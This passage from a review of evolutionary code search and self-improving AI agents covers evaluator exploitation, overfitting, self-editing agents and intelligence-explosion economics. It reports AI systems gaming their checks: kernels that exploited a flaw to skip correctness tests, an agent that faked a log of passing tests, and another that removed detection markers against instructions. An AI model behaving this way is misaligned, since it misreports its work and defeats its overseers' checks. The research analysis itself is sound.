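| 10 optimisation contests | 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |
| 10 Kaggle competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 | 6 |

The last row is the most relevant to learning code. AIDE is close to hill-climbing, because it keeps building on its best program. It mostly beat independent samples, so seeing earlier attempts helped, but choosing the best attempts as parents did not help, at least in these ten competitions. The samples are small, and Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem because of the cost.

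Novikov and colleagues found a larger role for evolution. When they gave the model the same starting program every time, AlphaEvolve did worse on both problems they tested. One was the kissing number in 11 dimensions, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch one central sphere. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593, while neither simple method got past 438 on a $20 budget. But ShinkaEvolve, which also uses evolution, got only 402, so evolution alone does not explain AlphaEvolve's success. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, as well as advice from mathematicians on how to set up the problems.

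Evolution probably helps most when a good solution takes many steps that build on each other, as the 15 mutations of the matrix program did, but many tasks don't need that. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 searches with four systems and found that the best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one. The searches also often reintroduced code they had deleted. About 30 per cent of the lines they added were exact copies of lines removed earlier in the same lineage.

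### New ideas or recalled ones

Pelleriti and colleagues also measured how much of the improvement came from tuning. They took 36 programs from the middle of searches on mathematical problems and gave each to an ordinary tuner, which could run it only 24 times. The tuner improved 22 of them. In 15 cases they compared a tuned program with the final program of the whole search, and in 13 of these the tuned program did at least as well. In one case the search reached a score of 0.521 after 100 steps, and the tuner reached 0.886. Much of the language models' search went into adjusting constants, which ADATE also handled poorly.

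Larger changes were rarer but more useful. The odds of raising the score were about 1.5 times as high for edits that changed the program's overall structure as for other edits, and about 3.6 times as high for edits that brought in an outside software library. Bringing in a library is a good example of recall, because the model retrieves an existing solution to part of the problem.

In another test, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best score in a search, and sent each one to a language model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the typical new program still got 76 per cent of the original score. Anyone with that model and prompt could therefore have obtained much of the improvement without relying on one lucky idea.

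MLEvolve's records contain two clear cases of the system recalling known techniques. In a competition on eye disease, it detected that it had stopped improving and added ResNet50, a well-known image network, alongside the one it was using. In a competition on bird calls, it replaced one published loss function with another that had worked in a separate line of attempts. Choosing the right known technique for a problem is a large part of machine-learning engineering.

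A search can also combine known techniques into a new result. Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 models trained on data up to January 2025, before AlphaEvolve's records appeared. The models could not have memorised those records, yet they matched several of them. None of the results on learning code described here is as clearly new as the 48-multiplication method, though the DiscoPOP loss, with its unusual shape, comes closest.

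People often supply the most valuable idea when they set up the problem. On one inequality, AlphaEvolve and every method that Gideoni and colleagues tested improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to let the search cover a larger class of functions, and all the methods they had tested reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 paper on how experts work with AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions.

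Asking the model for smaller pieces of code can also help. In *ImprovEvolve*, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) asked a language model for three short functions that create a starting arrangement, improve it and perturb it. Fixed code then calls them in turn. For 11 hexagons packed into a larger one, the larger hexagon's side length was 3.9245, compared with 3.9296 when the model wrote the whole program under the same limits. For 12 hexagons, the three functions set a new record, while the whole program failed because it let the hexagons overlap. ADATE's users had always had to work with one small function inside a fixed program.

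### Exploited evaluators

Evaluator exploitation is more likely when a language model writes the code changes, because the model contains a great deal of information about how test code works. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system for writing kernels, had made some operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users ran the code, and one found that a supposedly fast kernel was slower than the original. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

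*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in mathematics, where AlphaEvolve exploited evaluators that tested a condition only approximately. If a function must be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only 1,000 points, a candidate can score well by dipping below zero between them.

Rounding errors can look like progress even without an exploit. Du and colleagues count MLEvolve as the winner on a problem where its score is 0.03652988988003020 and AlphaEvolve's is 0.03652988988003016. The scores first differ in the sixteenth decimal place, which is within the error of ordinary computer arithmetic. Gideoni and colleagues treat such results as equal.

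Noise and overfitting are more common than outright exploits and matter more for learning code. Gideoni and colleagues used several systems to evolve programs that answer competition mathematics questions by calling a language model repeatedly. Each program's score came from only about 100 answers, so luck strongly influenced which program won. The winners' accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent on new questions, compared with about 5 per cent for asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. Retesting the best fifth of the programs with more repetitions found a better one, at about half the cost of testing every program that thoroughly.

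Pelleriti and colleagues used hidden tests to check programs that four systems had produced for optimisation contests. Two of the systems overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points. Another system gained 1,606 points on the same problem.

The defences depend on what the code does. When AlphaEvolve made another kernel 32 per cent faster, Novikov and colleagues compared every candidate's output with that of the original code on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a stricter check for a mathematical bound. Each evaluation took about five hours on a graphics processor and used ordinary rounded arithmetic. The researchers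 then converted the best solution to exact fractions and recalculated everything, rounding only in the direction that could not make the result look better than it was.

Code for a learning algorithm has no exact answer to check against. MLEvolve uses a separate agent to look for leaks, such as a program that learns from the examples meant to test it, but that agent is a language model and can miss them. Autoresearch forbids changes to the scoring code, which rules out the crudest exploits. It still compares hundreds of versions on the same validation text, so a convincing test of the winner would need new text, new random starts and a larger model.

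## Search systems that rewrite themselves (1995–2026)

A search system improves itself directly only when it changes the parts that do the searching, such as the variation operator, the rule for choosing parents or the language model that writes new code. ADATE evolved neurons that made recurrent networks better at classifying time series, but this did not change how ADATE wrote programs. AlphaEvolve came slightly closer to self-improvement by speeding up the training of the Gemini models that propose its edits.

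In 1995, Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the LSTM's inventors, complained that genetic programming never improves its own method of generating code. He had already proposed a remedy in his 1987 diploma thesis, which he later described in slides for a talk as genetic programming applied recursively to itself (Schmidhuber, 2017). A second level of evolution improves the methods of the first, and a third improves the methods of the second. In the abstract, he warned that the computers of the time were clearly too weak for one of the thesis's approaches to produce real self-reference within a reasonable time.

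### Olsson's announcement and the 2002 papers

Olsson (2001) announced "a relatively easy way" to build systems that improve themselves "practically ad infinitum" in *Self-Improving Systems*, a short post published on the technology site Slashdot in October 2001. The post linked to a page on his college's website. One reader summarised the page as using a genetic algorithm to evolve better crossover and mutation operators, scored by the fitness of the programs they produce. Another compared the design to a flip-flop, a circuit in which two gates each feed the other. The comparison would fit two copies of a search that improve each other's operators, but the reader was joking. Several readers objected that the diagram showed the fitness function, the hardest part, only as a labelled box.

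Olsson (2002) then presented *Self Improving Genetic Programming*, a five-page paper, at a conference in Switzerland, and Olsson and Wilcox (2002) presented a one-page poster, *Self-improvement For The ADATE Automatic Programming System*, in New York. The poster's keywords include "mutation method" and "neutral evolution", so the component to be evolved was probably ADATE's variation operator. A self-improving version could have evolved the heuristics ADATE uses to combine its atomic transformations.

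Langdon's bibliography gives no abstract for either publication, so it is unclear how Olsson and Wilcox scored a new mutation method or whether one ever beat the original. Olsson's abstract for a 2007 talk lists ADATE's applications and main parts but doesn't mention self-improvement. This is weak evidence that self-improvement did not make ADATE much faster, since Olsson would probably have mentioned a large gain.

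### An experiment with evolved operators

In *Meta-Genetic Programming*, Edmonds reports a complete experiment on the same idea. The task was to find a logical formula that tests whether four bits contain an even number of ones. A population of 600 candidate formulas evolved alongside a separate population of 200 operators. Each operator was a small tree of instructions for moving around a formula and substituting one part for another.

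Edmonds varied the operators themselves with ten fixed operators. Nine graft part of one tree onto another, and one copies. A designer can add more levels, but the last level has to be fixed or act on itself.

An operator's score was the average proportional change in the scores of the formulas it altered. This took little extra computation, because the search had to score the new formulas anyway. In early trials, Edmonds applied 200 random operators to 10,000 formulas for a three-bit version of the task. The average score rose only from 4.01 to 4.06, slightly less than selection alone would have achieved. The formulas also became more alike, which left less variation for selection to act on. Operators equivalent to half of a standard crossover preserved variety well but lowered scores by about 2 per cent on average, so scoring operators by their immediate effect penalised them despite their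 usefulness.

Operators that only copied formulas caused another problem. Most operators that changed formulas did some harm, so copying earned an above-average score and the copying operators soon dominated. Edmonds had to penalize them heavily and remove the instructions that destroyed the most variety.

After these repairs, the best of six runs solved the four-bit task in 1,050 minutes, compared with 2,380 minutes for the best of six runs of ordinary genetic programming. Edmonds calls these runs typical. The two methods also used different selection rules, so the comparison is not fully controlled. The evolved operators had also evolved to make formulas larger, which made them more likely to solve this task. When Edmonds limited the formulas' depth to 14, progress stopped as soon as they reached the limit.

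### The cost of searching over searchers

An operator's immediate effect is a poor guide to its long-term value. The direct way to measure the long-term value is to run a whole search with the new operator and see how good the final programs are. If one search needs $N$ evaluations of $t$ seconds each, testing $M$ changes to the search takes about

$$M \times N \times t \text{ seconds.}$$

For a search with a million evaluations of one second each, the cost is:

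| Changes tested | One processor | 1,000 processors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6 days | 17 minutes |
| 1,000 | 32 years | 11.6 days |
| 1,000,000 | 32,000 years | 32 years |

A million candidates is a modest number for ADATE when it evolves an ordinary program. Testing that many candidates to evolve its own mutation method would take a thousand processors 32 years. Its neuron searches were even larger, and at three days per search, testing 1,000 changes to ADATE on that task would have taken about eight years.

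Chance also makes it hard to tell whether a change improves a search, because the same search can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Suppose a change raises the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, a gain that few changes are likely to exceed. An experimenter would need nearly 400 runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

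The expense can still be worthwhile if people use the improved search often enough. A change that makes a search $s$ times as fast saves $N t\,(1 - 1/s)$ seconds in every later search of the same size. The number of later searches needed to repay the cost is therefore

$$\frac{M N t}{N t\,(1 - 1/s)} = \frac{M}{1 - 1/s}.$$

If the best of 1,000 changes doubles the speed, it takes 2,000 searches to recover the time spent testing them all. If the best change adds only 10 per cent, it takes 11,000 searches. Faster computers don't alter these numbers, because $N$ and $t$ cancel out. A change could also help by finding programs that the old search would never have reached.

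A practical self-improving system therefore has to test few changes or find a substitute that takes less compute than running the whole search. Language models help reduce the number of tests because a larger share of their proposals is sensible. The systems below differ mainly in which substitute they use.

### SOAR trains the model that proposes programs

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes SOAR, a system that retrains its own variation operator. SOAR solves puzzles from ARC-AGI, each of which shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. SOAR's language model writes the rule as a Python program.

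Each round has a search phase and a learning phase:

1. The model writes 3,000 programs for a puzzle.
2. It makes 3,000 attempts to repair them, after seeing what each program got wrong. The search favours promising programs but keeps trying others.
3. All 6,000 programs vote on the answer, and programs that fit more of the examples have more weight.
4. SOAR fine-tunes the model on a selection of these programs and starts again.

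Most attempts fail, so there would be few correct programs to learn from. SOAR therefore relabels failed programs as correct solutions to different puzzles. For example, if a puzzle requires flipping the grid left to right but a program turns it upside down, SOAR pairs the program with a new puzzle that requires turning the grid upside down, and trains on the pair.

The relabelling helped only a little. On the 400 training puzzles, a model with 14 billion parameters solved 29.3 per cent before fine-tuning, 34.7 per cent after fine-tuning only on correct programs, and 36.5 per cent after fine-tuning on a relabelled mix of its best and worst attempts. Fine-tuning on a random relabelled sample gave 32.4 per cent, less than using correct programs alone.

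The table gives the share of the 400 test puzzles solved at successive stages:

| Model | Search with original model | Trained on its own attempts | Trained on all models' attempts | After two rounds on the test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 14.3% | 19.9% | 33.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 19.9% | 24.5% | 39.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 25.3% | 28.0% | 41.1% | 44.4% |
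| Qwen, 72 billion | 25.6% | 34.6% | 39.8% | 44.9% |
| Mistral Large, 123 billion | 26.3% | 28.5% | 40.1% | 45.5% |

In the last stage, SOAR trained on its attempts at the test puzzles without seeing the answers. A vote among all five models then solved 52 per cent of the puzzles.

For four of the five models, the largest gain came from the pooled attempts. The smallest model gained about 6 points from its own programs and another 13 from the pool, much of which larger models had written. The pool also covered more rounds of search, which may explain some of the difference. Still, part of SOAR's success seems to come from models learning from one another's programs, which a single system improving itself could not do.

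SOAR avoids the $M \times N \times t$ computation because it never compares thousands of altered searches. It makes one change per round, and gradient descent determines that change from programs the search has already produced. Each round still requires 2.4 million programs per model for 400 puzzles. Pourcel and colleagues report that gains shrink in later rounds and suspect that the programs become too similar, the same problem that Edmonds had. Better models can also make such a search unnecessary. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from 2025, solved 38.3 per cent of the test puzzles with a single program each, more than the smallest SOAR model solved after all its training and 6,000 attempts per puzzle.

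### The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code

In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will increase its expected reward. Such proofs are infeasible for realistic systems. For example, nobody can prove that a language model will work better with an extra tool. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes instead of requiring a proof.

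Their system evolves coding agents, which are Python programs that let a language model read, write and run code. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. A language model reads the logs of the parent's failures and suggests a feature, which the parent adds to a copy of its own code. The copy joins the archive if it can still edit code.

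The score comes from SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems from open-source Python projects. New agents attempt 10 problems, those that can still edit code attempt 50 more, and the very best attempt 200 in total. The score also substitutes for a full search. Editing an agent is a programming task, so Zhang and colleagues assume that agents that solve more programming problems will also be better at improving themselves.

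After 80 iterations over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems, up from 20 per cent for the first. Among other improvements, it replaced specific lines rather than whole files, and it made several attempts at a problem and used a language model to choose the best. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 problems used for selection, but from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. About a third of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the selection problems.

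Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row, in which the first agent made all the edits, is the most informative about self-improvement. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so letting agents edit themselves accounts for about 11 points of the 30-point gain. More direct evidence is the share of new agents that could still edit code, which was 51 per cent in the full system and 33 per cent when only the first agent made edits. The agents therefore seem to have become better at modifying code like their own, though these figures describe single runs. Zhang and colleagues repeated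 the full system only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3.

The choice of language model mattered at least as much as the agent's code. The agents in the Polyglot tests used OpenAI's o3-mini. When Zhang and colleagues ran the original agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 32.0 per cent of the full benchmark, more than the evolved agent had with o3-mini. The evolved agent solved 33.3 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the evolved code hardly helped that model. The agent from the SWE-bench run transferred much better to a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original agent.

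Some agents gained credit by cheating. Sakana AI, which took part in the project, reported that one agent had faked a log of passing tests that it had never run. The team then used the system to search for agents that fabricate less. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detection code relied on, even though it had been instructed not to. People noticed because the archive records every change.

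### Whether good agents have good descendants

The best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their own parents, and always choosing the best agent as the parent gave a worse result. Both facts cast doubt on using an agent's score to predict how well it will improve itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. For each agent in a finished search, they found the highest score any of its descendants reached. They then calculated how strongly this correlated with the quantity each system uses to choose parents, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none. The systems included SICA, another self-editing agent, from 2025.

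| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

In the weighted figures, an agent counts for more if its prediction uses more test results. An agent's own score predicts its descendants' success only weakly. Noise probably accounts for some of that weakness, since a score of around 50 per cent on 60 problems has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

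The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead scores an agent by its clade, the biologists' term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It divides the number of tests the clade has passed by the number it has taken. Suppose each agent takes 60 tests. Agent A passes 30 and its two children pass 12 and 15, so its clade has passed 57 of 180 tests, or 32 per cent. Agent B passes only 24, but its two children pass 30 and 33, so its clade has passed 87 of 180, or 48 per cent. A search guided by individual scores would choose A over B as the next parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would choose B.

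It also runs fewer tests on each agent, giving agents one problem at a time and soon stopping tests of those that keep failing. Under its rule for adding agents, 800 tests are enough for about 55 agents at roughly 15 tests each, compared with only 13 agents at 60 tests each. Fewer tests make each agent's own score less reliable, but the clade's total includes results from many relatives.

Wang and colleagues started all three systems with the same agent and allowed each 800 tests. On 60 SWE-bench problems, the starting agent solved 24, and the best agents from SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 30, 32 and 34. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's two-problem lead is too small to show that the clade measure leads to better agents. Its saving in computing time was clearer: it used 517 processor-hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. But both systems ran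 the same number of tests, so much of that saving probably came from keeping more processors busy at once.

A longer search, with 8,000 tests on all 500 problems, raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues then tried the winning agent on 207 problems from a related benchmark that the search had not used. It solved 83, compared with 72 for the first agent and 82 for SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people. All three used the same language model, GPT-5 mini. With the larger GPT-5, the evolved agent solved 18 more.

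Wang and colleagues also prove that a system given perfect information about each clade's future could act as a Gödel machine. They assume that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable and that every modification uses the same amount of resources. The real system can only estimate a clade's future from the descendants produced so far, so the proof gives a reason to use the measure but does not guarantee anything about the results.

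### The parts that stayed fixed

| System | What it changes | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| SOAR | The language model's weights | The search procedure, the training method and the puzzles |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and workflow | The language model, the archive, the parent-selection rule and the benchmarks |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and workflow | The language models, the parent-selection rule and the benchmarks |

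None of the three systems can improve every part of itself. SOAR's model learns to write better programs but can't reduce the number of attempts made on easy puzzles. The two Gödel machines can redesign an agent's tools, but the agent's language model doesn't change from one generation to the next. An agent may therefore run out of useful changes to its tools while the model remains the main limit on its performance.

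Some systems can change their own search procedure. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents (2026) and the earlier Gödel Agent can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, and this brought gains in several fields. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Gödel Agent as altering its own code while it runs. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its tools while working on a programming problem and so needs no separate search beforehand. However, a new rule for choosing parents shows its value only after many generations, so a fair test of each rule again requires a whole search, which takes a lot of computation.

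An obvious next step is to train an agent's language model as well as edit its code. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but left this out because training a large model takes so much computation. Wang and colleagues also suggest updating the weights in future work. Pourcel and colleagues suggest adding SOAR's training to systems such as AlphaEvolve, which would then learn from their own search records. Training each of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 agents for even one day on the same hardware would have taken 80 days. The system could reduce this if it could predict from short runs which changes were worth training in full.

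A better reason to keep the evaluation fixed is that a system that could rewrite its own tests could raise its score by making them easier. The agent that removed the detection markers did something very similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the problems evolve along with the agents, so that improvement does not depend on one benchmark. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a good problem, or the system could drift towards easy ones.

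## Whether automated algorithm design speeds up AI research (2013–2026)

A search can speed up AI research without rewriting itself. If it finds a faster kernel or a better optimiser, later training runs cost less, and a laboratory can spend the savings on more experiments or larger models. These may help it find the next improvement. Whether this produces a lasting acceleration depends on how much of the work each improvement affects and how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

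### Speeding up one part of training

If a part that accounts for a share $s$ of training cost becomes $k$ times as fast, the rest still costs $1-s$ and the improved part costs $s/k$. Total speed therefore rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}.$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The table shows the total speed-up for a few cases:

| Share of cost improved | Part 1.23 times as fast | Part 10 times as fast | Part takes no time |
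|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.20 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

AlphaEvolve improved a kernel used to train Gemini, which cut training time by roughly 1 per cent. To double training speed, Google would need 69 separate savings of that size, each in a part that still had room for improvement.

Some parts of AI development have little room for improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that a kernel already running at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as fast. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which would produce "growth spurts" that end once the parts AI can't improve take up most of the resources. AlphaEvolve's kernels fit this description. Optimisers and architectures probably have more room for improvement, but testing them requires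 training models.

### When each gain helps find the next

A simple model shows when such gains build on each other. Let $S$ be the level of software, meaning how much work AI systems can do on a fixed amount of hardware, and let $R$ be all the research done so far. Suppose that

$$S = R^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = S.$$

The second equation assumes that AI systems do all the research, so software that is twice as good does research twice as fast. The exponent $r$ is the number of times software quality doubles each time accumulated research doubles.

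For $S$ to double, $R$ has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the one before, but the research goes twice as fast. The time needed changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{(1-r)/r}.$$

That is about 0.89 for $r=1.2$ and 1.35 for $r=0.7$. If the first doubling takes a year, the model gives:

| $r$ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
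|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 years | 0.35 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 years | 14.5 years | 53 years |

With $r=1.2$, the model gives infinitely many doublings in about nine years. That is impossible, so $r$ would have to fall at some point, but the model doesn't show when.

Researchers usually estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a given level of performance requires less computing. In their main calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and inputs both triple each year, which gives $r=1$, the threshold. They also list other estimates of efficiency growth, from 1.5 to 10 times a year, which give values of $r$ from 0.37 to 2.1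 if inputs still triple. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of $r$ from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, and warns that they rest on limited data.

The model also assumes full automation, but people still do much of the research today. For this case, Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much a better AI model raises research productivity. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to an AI model's score. The loop sustains its own acceleration if each point raises research productivity by at least $1/6.5$, or about 15 per cent. They roughly estimate the increase at 9 per cent, which is below this threshold.

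At 9 per cent, a 1 per cent efficiency gain leads to a further gain of about 0.6 per cent, then 0.35 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 per cent. AlphaEvolve's saving would thus be worth more than the initial gain, but it would not start a runaway process. Near the threshold, however, a small rise in the per-point figure greatly increases the total. At 14 per cent per point, the same saving would eventually grow to about 11 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues report that the true per-point figure has been rising.

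### Yudkowsky, Hanson, and Eth and Davidson

The argument dates back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good predicted that a machine more intelligent than people would design still better machines and so cause an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), recast this as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability a mind gains when it uses its extra ability to improve itself. He argued that the returns could be high and used human evolution as evidence. Natural selection turned ape-like ancestors into humans within a few million years, without any obvious sign that each gain in intelligence was much harder than the last. But natural selection was not an intelligent designer working on its own code, so the comparison provides little evidence about the value of $r$ for training algorithms.

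Robin Hanson, an economist who had debated the subject with Yudkowsky since 2008, doubted that a single project could improve itself far beyond the rest of the world. He argued that ability comes mostly from many specialised tools and pieces of knowledge, which different groups develop and then trade or copy. Any acceleration should therefore be spread across the economy, in his view.

Program search has produced evidence for both views. Each neuron that ADATE evolved suited one kind of data, which fits Hanson's picture of many narrow improvements. But replacing the language model in a code-editing search has often helped at least as much as redesigning the search, so general ability matters too.

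In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether software progress would accelerate if AI systems could do all the work of AI research and hardware stayed fixed. They think it plausibly would, because available estimates suggest that $r$ could be above 1. The modest gains from today's searches neither confirm nor refute this claim, because it concerns a future in which people are no longer needed for the research.

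Others expect computing power to limit any such acceleration. An idea for a new optimiser is of little use until someone has trained models with it, and a million AI researchers sharing today's chips would spend most of their time waiting for results. Some models of the acceleration leave out this limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, covers only the replacement of human thinking by AI, and states that it does not describe when a shortage of computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion.

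### Whether research labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this limit. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, between research labour and the computing power used for experiments. Above 1, more labour can make up for a lack of compute. Below 1, the scarcer input holds back the other. The table shows what happens if labour becomes 100 times as plentiful while compute stays the same, assuming that the two start out equally important:

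| $\sigma$ | Increase in effective research |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 35 times |
| 0.5 | just under 2 times |
| close to 0 | none |

The middle row comes from the partial speed-up formula with $s = 1/2$ and $k = 100$. Whitfill and Wu show that when $\sigma$ is below 1, software progress on fixed hardware can become explosive only if progress makes further proportional gains easier to find. They consider that condition implausible.

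Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations. The method relies on how laboratories respond to prices. If wages rise relative to the cost of compute, and laboratories respond by buying much more compute per employee, labor and compute are probably good substitutes.

Measuring compute as raw calculations gives σ = 2.58. Over the period, calculations became far cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories shifted their spending towards them, as one would expect if compute could substitute for people.

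But a laboratory that trains larger models may also need larger experiments. In an alternative version, Whitfill and Wu therefore count how many experiments a laboratory could run near the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that extra staff could not replace the experiments. In this version $\sigma$ is −0.10, a negative value that makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

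The disagreement is about whether small experiments are good enough, and the data are too weak to settle it. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of possible large experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that the alternative estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in the same year that 90 per cent of research and development compute went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. The categories may not match exactly, but this ratio of research to training compute is 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu assumed.

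The higher estimate is also uncertain because it depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different calculation, $\sigma$ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line of 1. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 would imply the opposite conclusion about an explosion.

The searches suggest that better proposals can replace some, but not all, of the compute. Language models made most of ADATE's low-compute early tests unnecessary, but AlphaEvolve still has to run thousands of programs. If the important tests have to use large models, as in Whitfill and Wu's alternative version, even excellent proposals will have to wait for the compute to test them.

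### How much past progress depended on scale

Whether small experiments are good enough depends partly on whether an algorithm's advantage stays the same as models grow. One study estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tried to find out where that gain came from.

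They first removed individual improvements from a small transformer, such as its activation function, normalisation, learning-rate schedule or optimiser, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, gave a predicted 21.7-fold gain, but the measured combined gain was only 7.9-fold because the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain on small models.

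They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute to reach an easy target and a 29th as much to reach a harder one. Its advantage therefore grew with scale. Extending these trends to the amount of compute used for a large model in 2023 gives the following breakdown:

| Change | Estimated efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times |
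| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements whose benefit does not depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, the first two rows account for 88 per cent of the total. The result depends on a very long extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope would become a large one by 2023. The total is also lower than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better tuning might have helped the LSTMs, since Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on how to scale them.

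Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of the public model designs and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At the largest scale they tested, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model code made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The gain from model code, about 24 per cent a year, includes changes to architectures, optimisers, initialisation and learning-rate schedules, which are the usual targets of program search.

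That figure probably understates the value of the code. Patel and Han argue that much model research made larger training runs possible, for instance by preventing gradients from exploding or memory from running out. A small model has few of these problems, so a test on small models captures little of the benefit of solving them. They also think careful data filtering may matter less for large models.

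### What a search on small models can miss

Lion's advantage on language models disappeared as the models grew, and Muon's shrank. Researchers can detect such losses by retesting a search's winners on larger models, as Chen and colleagues did. The opposite mistake, described by Gundlach and colleagues, is harder to correct. A staged search could discard an algorithm for doing slightly worse than its rivals on small models, before any test showed that it does much better on large ones.

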